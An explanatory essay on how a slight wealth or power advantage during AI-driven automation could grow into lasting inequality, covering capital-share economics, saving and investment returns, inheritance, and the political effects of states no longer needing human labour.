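# How a Small Advantage for One Class During Automation Could Become Lasting and Severe Inequality

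## What the concern is and what it assumes

Transformative automation would enable machines to do nearly all economically valuable work, so that human labour no longer limits production. The transition is the period in which the economy moves from depending on people to depending on machines. One concern is that a group with only a slight advantage during this period could go on to hold most wealth and power, with no later event to undo the result. The concern grew out of a debate about inherited wealth that the economist Thomas Piketty reopened in 2013 with *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Economists, philosophers and at least one central banker have since discussed it in relation to AI.

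In a hypothetical country, two equally large groups of households own 51 and 49 per cent of the wealth when automation begins. Both live mostly on wages, so the difference is hardly noticeable. The slightly richer group happens to keep more of its money in company shares, the other more in family homes. Machines then take over production, wages shrink to a small part of anyone's income, and the shares do better than the houses. If, for illustration, the shareholders' wealth grows by 7 per cent a year and the homeowners' by 5, the shareholders own about 87 per cent of the country's wealth after a century and about 98 per cent after two. Almost all of this change comes from the difference in growth rates, since the shareholders' share after a century would still round to 87 per cent if the groups had started with equal wealth, and the split would have stayed at 51 to 49 if the growth rates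 had been equal.

This scenario requires three conditions, any of which can fail independently. First, some group must enter the transition with an advantage. Second, some feedback must enlarge that advantage, or it will persist without growing. In the example, the homeowners could sell their homes and buy the same shares, so a difference in growth that lasts for centuries needs an explanation, such as investments open only to the richer group. Third, the events that have broken up fortunes in the past (death, divided inheritance, new entrants, war, revolt, reform) must stop or become too weak to matter. Otherwise, the gap widens for a few generations until a tax, a war or a spendthrift heir narrows it again.

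All of this assumes automation, though in a weaker form than "nearly all work" might suggest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay that applies Piketty's argument to AI, Trammell and Patel count an economy as fully automated once capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People may still work in such an economy, and their wages may even be very high.

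### Where a first advantage could come from

The initial advantage is the easiest condition to accept, because wealth is already far from equal. In a speech titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said the bottom half of American households held less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth and the top tenth held 59 per cent. The argument is hardest to make when the classes start out nearly equal, so if a two-point lead can grow into near-total ownership, the larger leads that exist now can too.

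What people own matters as well as how much. Among the poorest half of Americans, about half of all wealth is real estate, usually the family home, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is about the worst thing to own when automation arrives. It isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. Its price also isn't mostly for land, which might gain value; the median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture.

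The rich can also gain an advantage by earning higher returns. Good investment advice has fixed costs, which take a smaller share of a large fortune. Piketty's evidence for higher returns came from American university endowments, where the largest funds earned the most between 1980 and 2010. The rich also have better access to young firms, which often grow fastest while they are still private and ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. A group that saves more of its income gets a similar benefit without any special access.

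A group might instead start with more influence over the rules and use it to shape taxes, regulation or the direction of technology in its own favour. That influence would matter most for rules that govern a one-time allocation of something new. For instance, if governments auctioned off the resources of space, whoever was richest at the time would be best placed to buy them.

Another possible advantage is earlier access to strong AI. Barr points out that AI companies use AI to develop the next generation of AI, so a lead in the technology helps them extend it, and he thinks the advantage of the industry's leaders may prove unprecedented. Workers with the best and most expensive models might likewise pull ahead of those with basic ones. But he gives equal weight to a future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and early access is worth little. In one experiment he describes, college-educated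 professionals finished writing assignments 40 per cent faster with AI and did them 18 per cent better, and those who had done worst without it improved most. The experiment tested AI as a tool for people who still have jobs, so it is better evidence about the start of the transition than about its end.

### How income divides, and when a lead grows

Capital here means everything productive other than human labour: machines, data centres, software, buildings, and the ownership claims on them. The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to capital's owners, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to workers. Trammell and Patel report that the capital share in developed countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. The size of the capital share matters because concentrated ownership of property makes incomes unequal only if that property earns a large part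 of all income. For example, two private firms produce most of America's carrots, but this barely affects the income distribution because carrots generate so little of total income.

Whether the capital share rises as owners accumulate capital depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As hammers accumulate, each one earns less and the people who can swing them earn more, so owners as a group get a smaller share of income by saving more. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when accumulating capital lowers the capital share in this way, which happens when the elasticity is below 1. When it is above 1, the two are gross substitutes and accumulation raises the capital share, as it might if robots could swing the hammers.

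The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If all income went to owners of capital and all Americans held the same mix of assets, the American income figure would rise to around 0.75, because each person's income would be proportional to their wealth. But the rich own a far larger share of the productive kinds of capital, so Trammell and Patel suggest the figure might settle at around 0.95.

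In both calculations, existing ownership comes to matter more, but no lead grows. Automation could therefore produce extreme inequality in a single jump even if the feedback failed completely. The Gini coefficient is also poor at detecting a split between classes. If the shareholders and homeowners of the earlier example were each equal among themselves, their wealth Gini after two centuries would be 0.48, well below the American figure today, even though half the population would own 2 per cent of all wealth.

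For a lead to grow, the leaders' wealth or power has to increase faster than everyone else's. Tom Davidson gives an extreme example in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If bigger economies grow faster, 51 of them can form a trading bloc, shut out the other 49 and eventually make them economically irrelevant. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. This doesn't happen if everyone grows at the same steady rate. Even if growth accelerates, Davidson thinks those behind might keep up by copying the leaders' technology.

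### The events that used to reset fortunes

Death has been the most regular of the resets, though how much it reduces a fortune depends on how the estate is divided and what heirs do with it. Splitting an estate among several children leaves smaller fortunes with each generation, whereas passing it whole to the eldest keeps it large. Menchik (1980) found that parents usually divided their estates equally among their children. Heirs also squander money. Both checks could weaken if people live much longer, or if they put their wealth in trusts that descendants cannot quickly spend.

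The evidence is mixed on how much death limits political power. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg estimating that an end to ageing would keep the average dictator in office only four years longer, since dictators mostly lose power in other ways.

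New entrants have also helped keep the advantages of wealth from lasting. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, gives the example of the rocket companies Blue Origin and SpaceX. Blue Origin started two years earlier and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still beat it decisively, because it is surprisingly hard to attract the most talented people with money. If AI can do the work of those people, anyone rich enough to pay for the computers can run as many copies as they like, and a poorer newcomer can no longer win by attracting better talent.

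The large, society-wide resets have mostly been disasters. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Scheidel surveys inequality since the Stone Age and concludes that only violent shocks have significantly reduced it: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague. An army of obedient robots would make revolution harder, and a single dominant power would have no outside enemy to fear. Reform is the only reset anyone would want to keep, and Piketty gives it more weight than his critics tend to assume. He is best known for claiming that wealth concentrates when the return on capital, r, exceeds the economy's growth rate, g, but in Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016) he denies that this gap is his main tool for explaining the twentieth century. He also points to institutional change and political shocks.

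The concern would hold even if some of these checks remained, as long as they worked more slowly than the gap widened. If leading fortunes doubled every year or two, they would double ten or more times between resets that came once in a generation.

### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on early events that could easily have gone differently. In an automated economy, who ends up on top could be path-dependent even if the level of inequality is not. Without heavy taxes, such an economy might be almost certain to become very unequal, while chance determined which group came out ahead. A slight early advantage mainly affects which group comes out ahead.

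Lock-in is a stronger idea and harder to define. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if observers face "notable uncertainty" about its final form until then, but much less afterwards, when far fewer outcomes still have a real chance. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers this to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape, because that definition leaves out some of what he regards as the central cases, in which rulers or owners could change things but never choose to.

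The definition allows for later change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its form of government might later change a great deal, but its victory would still have ruled out many possible futures. MacAskill concedes that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, since nobody has said exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". He adds that lock-in could begin before anyone has the means to make it permanent. A government sure of ten years in power might use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A family or company could try to extend its hold on a fortune in the same way.

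### Unequal incomes, unequal power and deprivation

People often use "inequality" to mean unequal incomes, unequal power or absolute deprivation, but these can occur separately. The homeowners in the earlier example fall far behind the shareholders but are not poor, since their wealth multiplies about 130 times in the first century.

L Rudolf L makes the same point with a larger sum in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad, the gift would be worth $500,000 for every person on Earth after that wealth had doubled 16 times. This would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months. The essay's concern is that present imbalances of power might be "amplified and then turned immutable", so that nobody born outside the ruling group could ever rise into it.

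Deprivation is still possible. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people who come out of the transition with few savings and no labour they can sell could not support themselves. A regular cash payment from the state would support them, but they would depend on the state continuing to pay, and would control the machines only through their votes. Trammell and Ho do not think the payments would have to stop. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to groups whose labour is not considered very valuable, above all the elderly. This precedent is weaker than it looks, however, because those countries still depend on the labour of everyone else.

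### The three positions

Trammell and Patel hold that once capital can truly replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to the most patient savers among them, unless governments tax capital heavily and across borders. L Rudolf L, and later Drago and Laine (2025) in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from power and argue that states and companies that no longer need people's work lose their reason to invest in people, and that today's hierarchy may become permanent. The economist Brian Albrecht, a sceptic, argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the capital share could rise a long way and then stop.

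Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make machines much easier to substitute for workers, but he doubts the feedback, in which returns stay high enough for capital to grow without limit. He argues that each additional machine tends to add less value than the last, and that the rapid progress that lets machines replace people also soon makes existing machines obsolete. A capital share that levelled off at 70 per cent of income would transform the economy but still leave workers with the other 30 per cent.

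## The case that early owners of capital end up with nearly everything

Piketty argued that for centuries the rich could accumulate capital without greatly reducing its returns, so their share of income tended to rise until a war or a reckless heir interrupted it. Trammell and Patel side with his critics, who hold the more common view that accumulation corrected itself in the past because it lowered returns and raised wages. But they argue that machines able to replace workers would end this correction, and that Piketty's account would then describe the future much better than it describes the past.

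### How accumulation has corrected itself

They illustrate the correction with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Any one owner can earn more by digging another oasis, which slightly lowers the price of water. If all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that their combined income drops, even though they sell far more water, and everyone else gets cheap water. Each owner still had good reason to dig, since most of the fall in price came from the other owners' digging.

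Economists often describe such effects with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left[aK^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-a)L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If each machine and each worker earns what it adds to output, then

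$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

The exponent is negative when capital and labor are gross complements (*σ* below 1) and positive when they are gross substitutes (*σ* above 1), so accumulation lowers the capital share in the first case and raises it in the second.

Suppose capital starts with one third of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is one half, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its starting value and the capital share drops to about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises by a factor of the square root of ten and the capital share reaches about 61 per cent. The table adds two more cases and gives the other results as multiples of their starting values.

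| Elasticity | Capital share | Return on each unit of capital | Total capital income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.22 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.54 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Perfect substitutes | 83% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If capital grows tenfold and the elasticity is 0.5, owners end up earning a fifth as much from it in total, like the owners of the oases. If the elasticity is 2, wages still rise by about 70 per cent, so a higher capital share need not make workers poorer. The return on capital falls in that case too, but in this example it can never drop below a third of its starting level, however much capital accumulates, so owners can keep reinvesting at a profit. Trammell and Patel think that the elasticity has been below 1, as most estimates suggest, and that automation will push it above 1.

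### What changes when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how automation could do this. They divide all work into small tasks, some of which machines can do and some of which only people can do. The tasks are gross complements, so plenty of one is a poor replacement for another. While some tasks still need people, workers concentrate on those, and additional capital makes workers relatively scarcer and better paid. Once machines can do every task, the production function becomes

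$$Y = A(K+L)$$

where *A* is what one unit of either capital or labour produces. A machine now earns *A* whether there are ten machines or ten billion. Someone who saves and buys another machine no longer lowers anyone else's return or raises anyone's wage. This is the bottom row of the table. A second tenfold rise in capital would take the capital share from 83 to 98 per cent, and it would go on approaching 100.

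Workers can lose their advantage before automation is complete, even if tasks are strong complements. In one example that Korinek and Suh calculate, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do ten tasks in every eleven. At that point, capital earns ten times as much as labour.

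Even a few tasks that still need people matter a great deal in this model. If 1 per cent of tasks always needed people, the capital share would peak at 99 per cent, when there were 99 units of capital for each worker. Further accumulation would make people scarce again and lower the capital share. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, it would be back to about half by the time capital had grown another hundredfold. Accumulation therefore shifts income back towards workers again unless machines take over the remaining tasks at least as fast as capital accumulates.

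Some tasks might still need people simply because customers prefer a human to do them, as at a concert. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell's follow-up, shows that even a mild preference of this kind could matter. In his example, machine-made goods can give a consumer up to ten times as much satisfaction as human performances ever could, but each extra unit of either adds less than the last. With one unit of each, about 9 per cent of spending goes to people. Their share rises to 52 per cent with five units of machine-made goods and 99 per cent with ten, because more machine-made goods then add almost no satisfaction and consumers prefer to spend on human performances.

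Trammell still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because machines can make new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. People invented cars and smartphones instead, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. The analogy shows that new goods can keep a fixed human service from coming to dominate spending. It is weaker evidence about labour as a whole, because making cars and smartphones also took many workers.

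Trammell makes two further arguments. Concerts take time, which people may prefer to spend on much better machine-made entertainment. Wealth will also accumulate among people who would rather own more capital than buy performances, so their tastes will increasingly determine what the economy produces. He says these arguments are of "varying rigor" and accepts that demand for human work will probably slow the decline.

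### Level advantages and rate advantages

The shareholders in the earlier example had both a level advantage, meaning a larger starting stock of wealth, and a rate advantage, meaning faster growth of that stock. When people live off capital, their wealth grows at the return they earn multiplied by the fraction of it they save. For two people with wealth *W*₁ and *W*₂,

$$\frac{W_1(t)}{W_2(t)} = \frac{W_1(0)}{W_2(0)}\,e^{(s_1r_1-s_2r_2)t}$$

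where *s* is each person's saving rate, *r* is their return and *t* is the number of years. If both save the same fraction and earn the same return, the exponent is zero. Someone who starts 10 per cent ahead will still be 10 per cent ahead after a thousand years, even if both have become immensely rich.

Scott Alexander summarises L Rudolf L's argument for such a frozen distribution of wealth in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). In this scenario, everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same return. Nobody can catch up by working or founding a company, because AI does both better. Inequality may grow sharply just before this point, as some people own the right shares and others don't, but afterwards it stops changing.

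Now suppose the richer person saves 60 per cent of their capital income and the poorer one 50 per cent. At a return of 5 per cent, their wealth grows by 3 and 2.5 per cent a year, and after 30 years of continuous compounding the ratio between them rises from 1.10 to about 1.28. At a return of 100 per cent, their wealth grows by 60 and 50 per cent a year, and the ratio reaches about 22 over the same period. Their saving rates are the same in both cases, but the higher return makes the gap between their growth rates twenty times as large.

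High returns can just as easily erase a lead. If the poorer person is the one who saves 60 per cent, the richer person's 10 per cent lead disappears in about 19 years at a 5 per cent return, and in less than a year at 100 per cent. Astral Codex Ten gives a more extreme example in which everyone receives a basic income of 50,000 dollars and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of that income has 25 million dollars when the second year begins, while a friend who spent everything has only the next payment of 50,000.

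A small head start therefore has little effect if people's saving habits don't depend on how rich they are, but it matters much more if being richer makes wealth grow faster.

### Why richer owners might keep growing faster

The rich have historically saved a larger fraction of their income than the poor. Piketty explained this by the cost of subsistence, which takes up a smaller share of a large income. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because the pattern continues all the way up the income distribution. They think their argument doesn't depend on why the rich save more, because whoever persistently saves more will eventually be among the richest.

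Trammell suggested one motive in Patel's 2026 interview with him and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Some people quickly run out of uses for more capital, while others want to explore the universe or live forever. The second group saves more and in the long run owns most of the wealth. Imas objected that the great industrialists have tended to build libraries and buy things, since people accumulate wealth partly to be admired. Trammell answered that people with unlimited ambitions have always existed, but their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. On this view, the number of such people matters less than whether anything still breaks up their fortunes.

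Unequal access to private firms ties the growth of a person's wealth more directly to its size. Much of the economy's growth comes from young private firms taking customers from established ones. Ordinary savers get some indirect exposure, because public companies such as Microsoft own parts of private ones such as OpenAI and banks lend savers' deposits to private firms, but most of the gain goes to founders, early employees and large investors. If the richer person in the earlier example earned 6 per cent and the poorer one 5, and both saved half of what they earned, the ratio between them would again reach 1.28 after 30 years.

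Trammell and Patel give two reasons why this exclusion might continue. First, a growing part of firms' value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that firms prefer to keep secret. A large investor can afford to investigate such a firm, so it will pay more for a share than small investors would. Second, firms go public to raise money from more investors, but if a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else would have too little to invest to make going public worthwhile.

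AI could also make firms easier to assess and small savings easier to pool, and Trammell later put more weight on this. In the interview with Patel, he guessed that investing would keep becoming accessible to more people, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long.

Investors' attitude to risk could also produce a rate advantage. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs described in 1956, gives the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and with it the long-run growth rate. On a bet that pays even money and wins 60 per cent of the time, a Kelly investor stakes 20 per cent of their wealth each round, and their wealth typically grows by about 2 per cent a round. Someone who stakes only 5 per cent typically gains 0.9 per cent. Someone who stakes 40 per cent slowly loses money, because it takes a gain of 67 per cent to make up for a loss of 40. Staking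 everything produces the highest average result but almost certain ruin. After 200 rounds, the typical Kelly investor has about ten times as much as the typical investor who staked 5 per cent.

Trammell and Patel apply this to a whole economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, the people who invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends will, with enough time, almost certainly together own any given share of the world's wealth short of 100%. If only the rich can buy the best investments, the winners will be the Kelly investors who started out rich. Everyone else can hope to catch up only by taking unusually large risks, and most who try will go bust.

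Research on model markets supports the general idea under strict conditions. *SRB Measures For Certain Markov Processes* (2009) describes markets in which a single Kelly investor eventually dominates everyone using a different simple strategy. That investor must know the true probabilities, which is the main difficulty in practice. *Betting, Selection, and Luck* describes a betting market in which everyone follows the Kelly rule and the person with the most accurate beliefs eventually takes all the money. Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to make personal talent for investing irrelevant, but richer people might still be able to buy better advice.

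New people entering the economy can also prevent any group from taking over. In the model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), they keep the investors with the most accurate beliefs from driving out the rest. So it matters whether people without inherited wealth could still build fortunes after automation.

### Why founders would stop displacing old fortunes

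When a new company succeeds, its founders and early employees keep a share of the gains. This makes each generation more unequal, but it also keeps the largest new fortunes from going entirely to people who were already the largest investors. Trammell and Patel call this "wealth churn" and expect it to end when AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs. People can own such systems and leave them to their heirs, so the founders' share would go to someone who already had capital.

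Wages have also helped people catch up, though less dramatically. Suppose one person has 10,000 dollars, another has a million, and each saves 5,000 dollars a year from wages. In the first year, that adds 50 per cent to the smaller fortune and half a per cent to the larger one. Most people now build up wealth during their working lives and spend it in retirement, while their capital raises the next generation's wages. If labour earned almost nothing compared with capital, young people and poor countries would lose this way of catching up.

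Inheritance would then matter much more. Trammell and Patel argue that a child's place in the distribution would depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Parents now also pass on knowledge, culture and genes that help their children earn more, but these would lose their importance. If people lived much longer and parents kept their wealth until they died, children might be many times richer in their own last two or three decades than before. Parents may respond by handing wealth over earlier.

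Having many children would still divide a fortune. Astral Codex Ten considers whether artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children, but concludes that this wouldn't prevent lasting inequality, because other rich people would keep their fortunes whole. For the same reason, Trammell and Patel do not expect families with high birth rates to end up with most of the wealth.

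The remaining danger to an old fortune would be an heir who spent it. Neither that heir nor any descendant could ever earn it back, so families would have a strong reason to restrict what heirs can spend. Trusts already make this possible, and an older arrangement, the fee tail, made it even easier until most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago. AI may strengthen such restrictions, because an AI system may be easier to hold to a policy than a person is.

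Charitable foundations that spend slowly would benefit too. American law generally requires them to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, which uses up all the income of a foundation earning 5 per cent. A foundation earning 50 per cent could meet this requirement and reinvest nine tenths of its income.

### What the argument assumes

Trammell and Patel assume that governments redistribute little and that the rich don't become far more generous. They recommend heavy, progressive taxes on capital to prevent this outcome. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would intervene, because voters who tolerate large fortunes while capitalism drives growth may feel differently about immortal plutocrats who do no work.

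Property rights would also have to stay secure while the gap widened, and how long that takes depends on the return on capital. In the earlier example of two people who save 60 and 50 per cent, the higher saver would need about 900 years to own 99 per cent of their combined wealth at a 5 per cent return, but only 45 years at 100 per cent. Many legal systems have protected fortunes without interruption for 45 years, but none has done so for anything like 900. The argument is therefore much stronger if automation makes returns very high, although such rapid change might also put more strain on the law.

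Finally, the conclusion depends on people remaining the owners of capital. In *Dos Capital* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows if this and the other assumptions hold, and calls it "basic math". But he finds it odd to expect that AI systems able to do everything would leave human claims to whole galaxies alone. If the law allowed AI systems to own property, he expects they would earn the best returns and eventually hold all the capital, including what the early human owners started with.

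## The case that economic advantage turns into lasting political power

Even if early owners of capital received nearly all income, governments could tax them and share the proceeds. Whether they would depends on who controls governments once machines do the work. Several writers argue that states have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that automation would end this need.

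### Why states came to invest in ordinary people

For most of the 5,000 years since the first states formed, nearly all of them were dictatorships. Garfinkel (2021) points out in *Is democracy a fad?* that democracy became common only in the past two centuries. Such a short trend is weak evidence about the future on its own. Witch-hunting in Europe spread and vanished within about two centuries, while Christianity and Islam have lasted much longer. The reasons democracy spread therefore matter for predicting whether it will last.

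Garfinkel's explanation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from revolt. Industrialisation did both. Voters could easily divide a landlord's estate among the people who already farmed it, but a car factory is harder to divide without reducing its output, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from tax-funded schools, because they needed educated workers. Refusing reform became more dangerous because crowds gathered more easily in cities, governments relied on mass armies, and unrest in one industry could halt others that depended on it.

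L Rudolf L describes the same change from the state's side. He also credits Enlightenment ideas and greater wealth, but thinks people underrate the state's incentives. A feudal ruler did best by taking as much as possible from illiterate peasants and spending it on war, while an industrial state did better with skilled workers, free scientists and a prosperous middle class. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) likewise attributes modern democracy to an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

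### What automation would remove

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in people for two reasons: people produce taxes and profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Automation would remove the first reason. A government recovers part of the cost of a school when its pupils grow up, find jobs and pay tax, but it wouldn't recover that money if nobody hired them. Parents may still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine don't think this demand answers the concern, because the state would have less reason to pay teachers.

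If employment collapsed, the state would also need a new source of money. The journalist Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment provided just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the US in 2024 and 46 per cent in the UK. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Governments would therefore have to collect far more from companies, and would come to depend on them as they now depend on workers.

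Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that governments would have to bargain with AI companies over these taxes, which would give the companies a say in how governments spent the money. He adds that rich families could avoid some taxes by leaving the market. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, on what it buys and on the wages of its gardeners. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and kept its house, it would have no transactions to tax. The state could still tax the factory or the land, but only if it was strong enough to impose the tax. Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

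Garfinkel expects automation to reverse the effect industrialisation had on elites' incentives to accept democracy. They would have more to lose from democracy, because a large class living on welfare might demand radical redistribution, and owners who did no work could hardly claim to have earned their wealth. They would also have less to fear from refusing democracy if machines could suppress protests. He writes that "if I had to bet, I would bet against democracy," though he warns that theories of democracy are hard to confirm.

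However, a state that lost a reason to help people would not necessarily gain a reason to abandon them, and help would become much cheaper. If a country's output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the country produces today. Drago and Laine reply that states compete, so one that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind the others.

How far a country fell behind would depend on how much of its income it gave to its people. Suppose its economy grows by 20 per cent a year if it reinvests all its income. If it gave 1 per cent of that income to its people, it would grow by 19.8 per cent a year and be about 8 per cent smaller after 50 years than a rival that gave nothing. If it gave half, it would grow by 10 per cent a year and end up with little more than 1 per cent of its rival's output. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against equal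 shares than against a modest income for everyone.

### Countries that already depend less on their people's work

Rich countries already support many people who do not work. Pensioners are the main example in Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI*, and they probably keep their pensions more because they vote than because anyone needs their labour. But workers still pay for most of those pensions, so states that get most of their revenue from oil or minerals are a closer comparison to an automated economy.

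Drago and Laine compare automation to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. They suggest watching how much governments depend on taxes from a few companies. But this figure is of little use by itself, because countries with similar dependence on one industry can be rich or poor. Norway, one of the richest countries in the world, gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining, and an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

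Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption when it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Today's established democracies would enter the transition in a position more like Norway's, but by L Rudolf L's figures, only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Even Norway still needs people to run its government and defend it, so its experience cannot show what would happen if machines did those jobs too.

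Autocracies that depend on oil also differ greatly from one another in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

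The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by the threats that rulers think they face. Oman's sultan was fighting a left-wing rebellion when he began expanding public services. This suggests that a state can still support people it does not need as workers if ignoring them would be dangerous.

### How an elite can buy back power it has lost

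Formal power, such as the right to vote, comes from law and office, while actual power comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how a group that loses formal power can buy enough actual power to make up for the loss.

A small elite and a much larger body of citizens compete for control in every period. The winner chooses between economic rules that let wages rise and rules that hold them down, and also decides whether the next period will be democratic. In a democracy, the elite wins if

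$$\phi M\theta \geq \omega + \eta$$

Here *M* is the number of people in the elite, *θ* is what each of them spends on things like bribery, party funding or armed force, and *φ* is how much power each unit of spending buys. *ω* is the citizens' ability to organise, which varies unpredictably, and *η* is the formal advantage that democracy gives them. Without democracy, *η* is left out.

Citizens could also spend money on power, but in the model they don't, because each has too little to gain. Suppose there are 1,000 workers for every member of the elite, and repressive rules transfer $1,000 from each worker to the elite. Each member of the elite then gains $1 million and may pay for influence even though the rest of the elite will share the benefit. A worker with $1,000 at stake will not.

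Members of the elite keep spending until another unit of spending costs as much as it can be expected to bring them. What they gain by winning is the same in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If money also buys power equally well in both, they stop at the same chance of winning, which requires

$$\theta_{\text{democracy}} = \theta_{\text{dictatorship}} + \frac{\eta}{\phi M}$$

The elite's extra spending exactly cancels the power citizens gain from the vote. If the vote gives citizens 50 units of power and a unit of money buys one unit of power, an elite of 100 people can cancel it by spending half a unit more each. The country may switch between democracy and dictatorship, but the elite gets the economic rules it wants equally often under both. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is the American South after the Civil War, where former slaves gained the vote but planters preserved a low-wage plantation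 economy through disenfranchisement, intimidation and violence.

The elite's spending only partly offsets the citizens' formal advantage if money buys less power in a democracy. Democracy can become permanent if that advantage is large enough for the citizens to beat an elite that spends nothing, no matter how badly organised the citizens are. This may also depend on expectations, because under the same conditions the elite might keep spending and sometimes win. In a version of the model where constitutions are harder to change than economic rules, the result can be a "captured democracy", which survives but mostly chooses the economic rules that the elite prefers.

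This explains how an advantage persists, but not how it grows. When the offset is complete, the elite has the same chance of winning in every period, and its past winnings don't make it stronger. Carvalho describes a feedback loop that could make the advantage grow. AI companies use their profits to gain political influence, which brings them lighter regulation and government backing. They can then borrow more cheaply and buy up suppliers of energy, chips and other inputs, and the larger profits pay for more influence. He accepts that this loop would be weaker if advanced AI turned out to be cheap to develop and run, although companies selling applications of it might still become very powerful.

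### When workers can no longer strike

Strikes give workers power whether or not the law favours them. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. American dockworkers went on strike the following year and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not a total ban on automation. Both groups could bargain because their employers still needed them. Employers whose machines already did the work would lose nothing if people refused to do it.

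Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not include automation, but if citizens lost the ability to strike, *ω*, their ability to organise, would fall. If it fell slightly, the elite could spend less and still win as often as before, so the rules would not change. If it fell a long way, the elite would win more often without spending anything. The greatest change could come in countries where democracy had seemed permanent, because the vote might no longer protect citizens when they were least organised.

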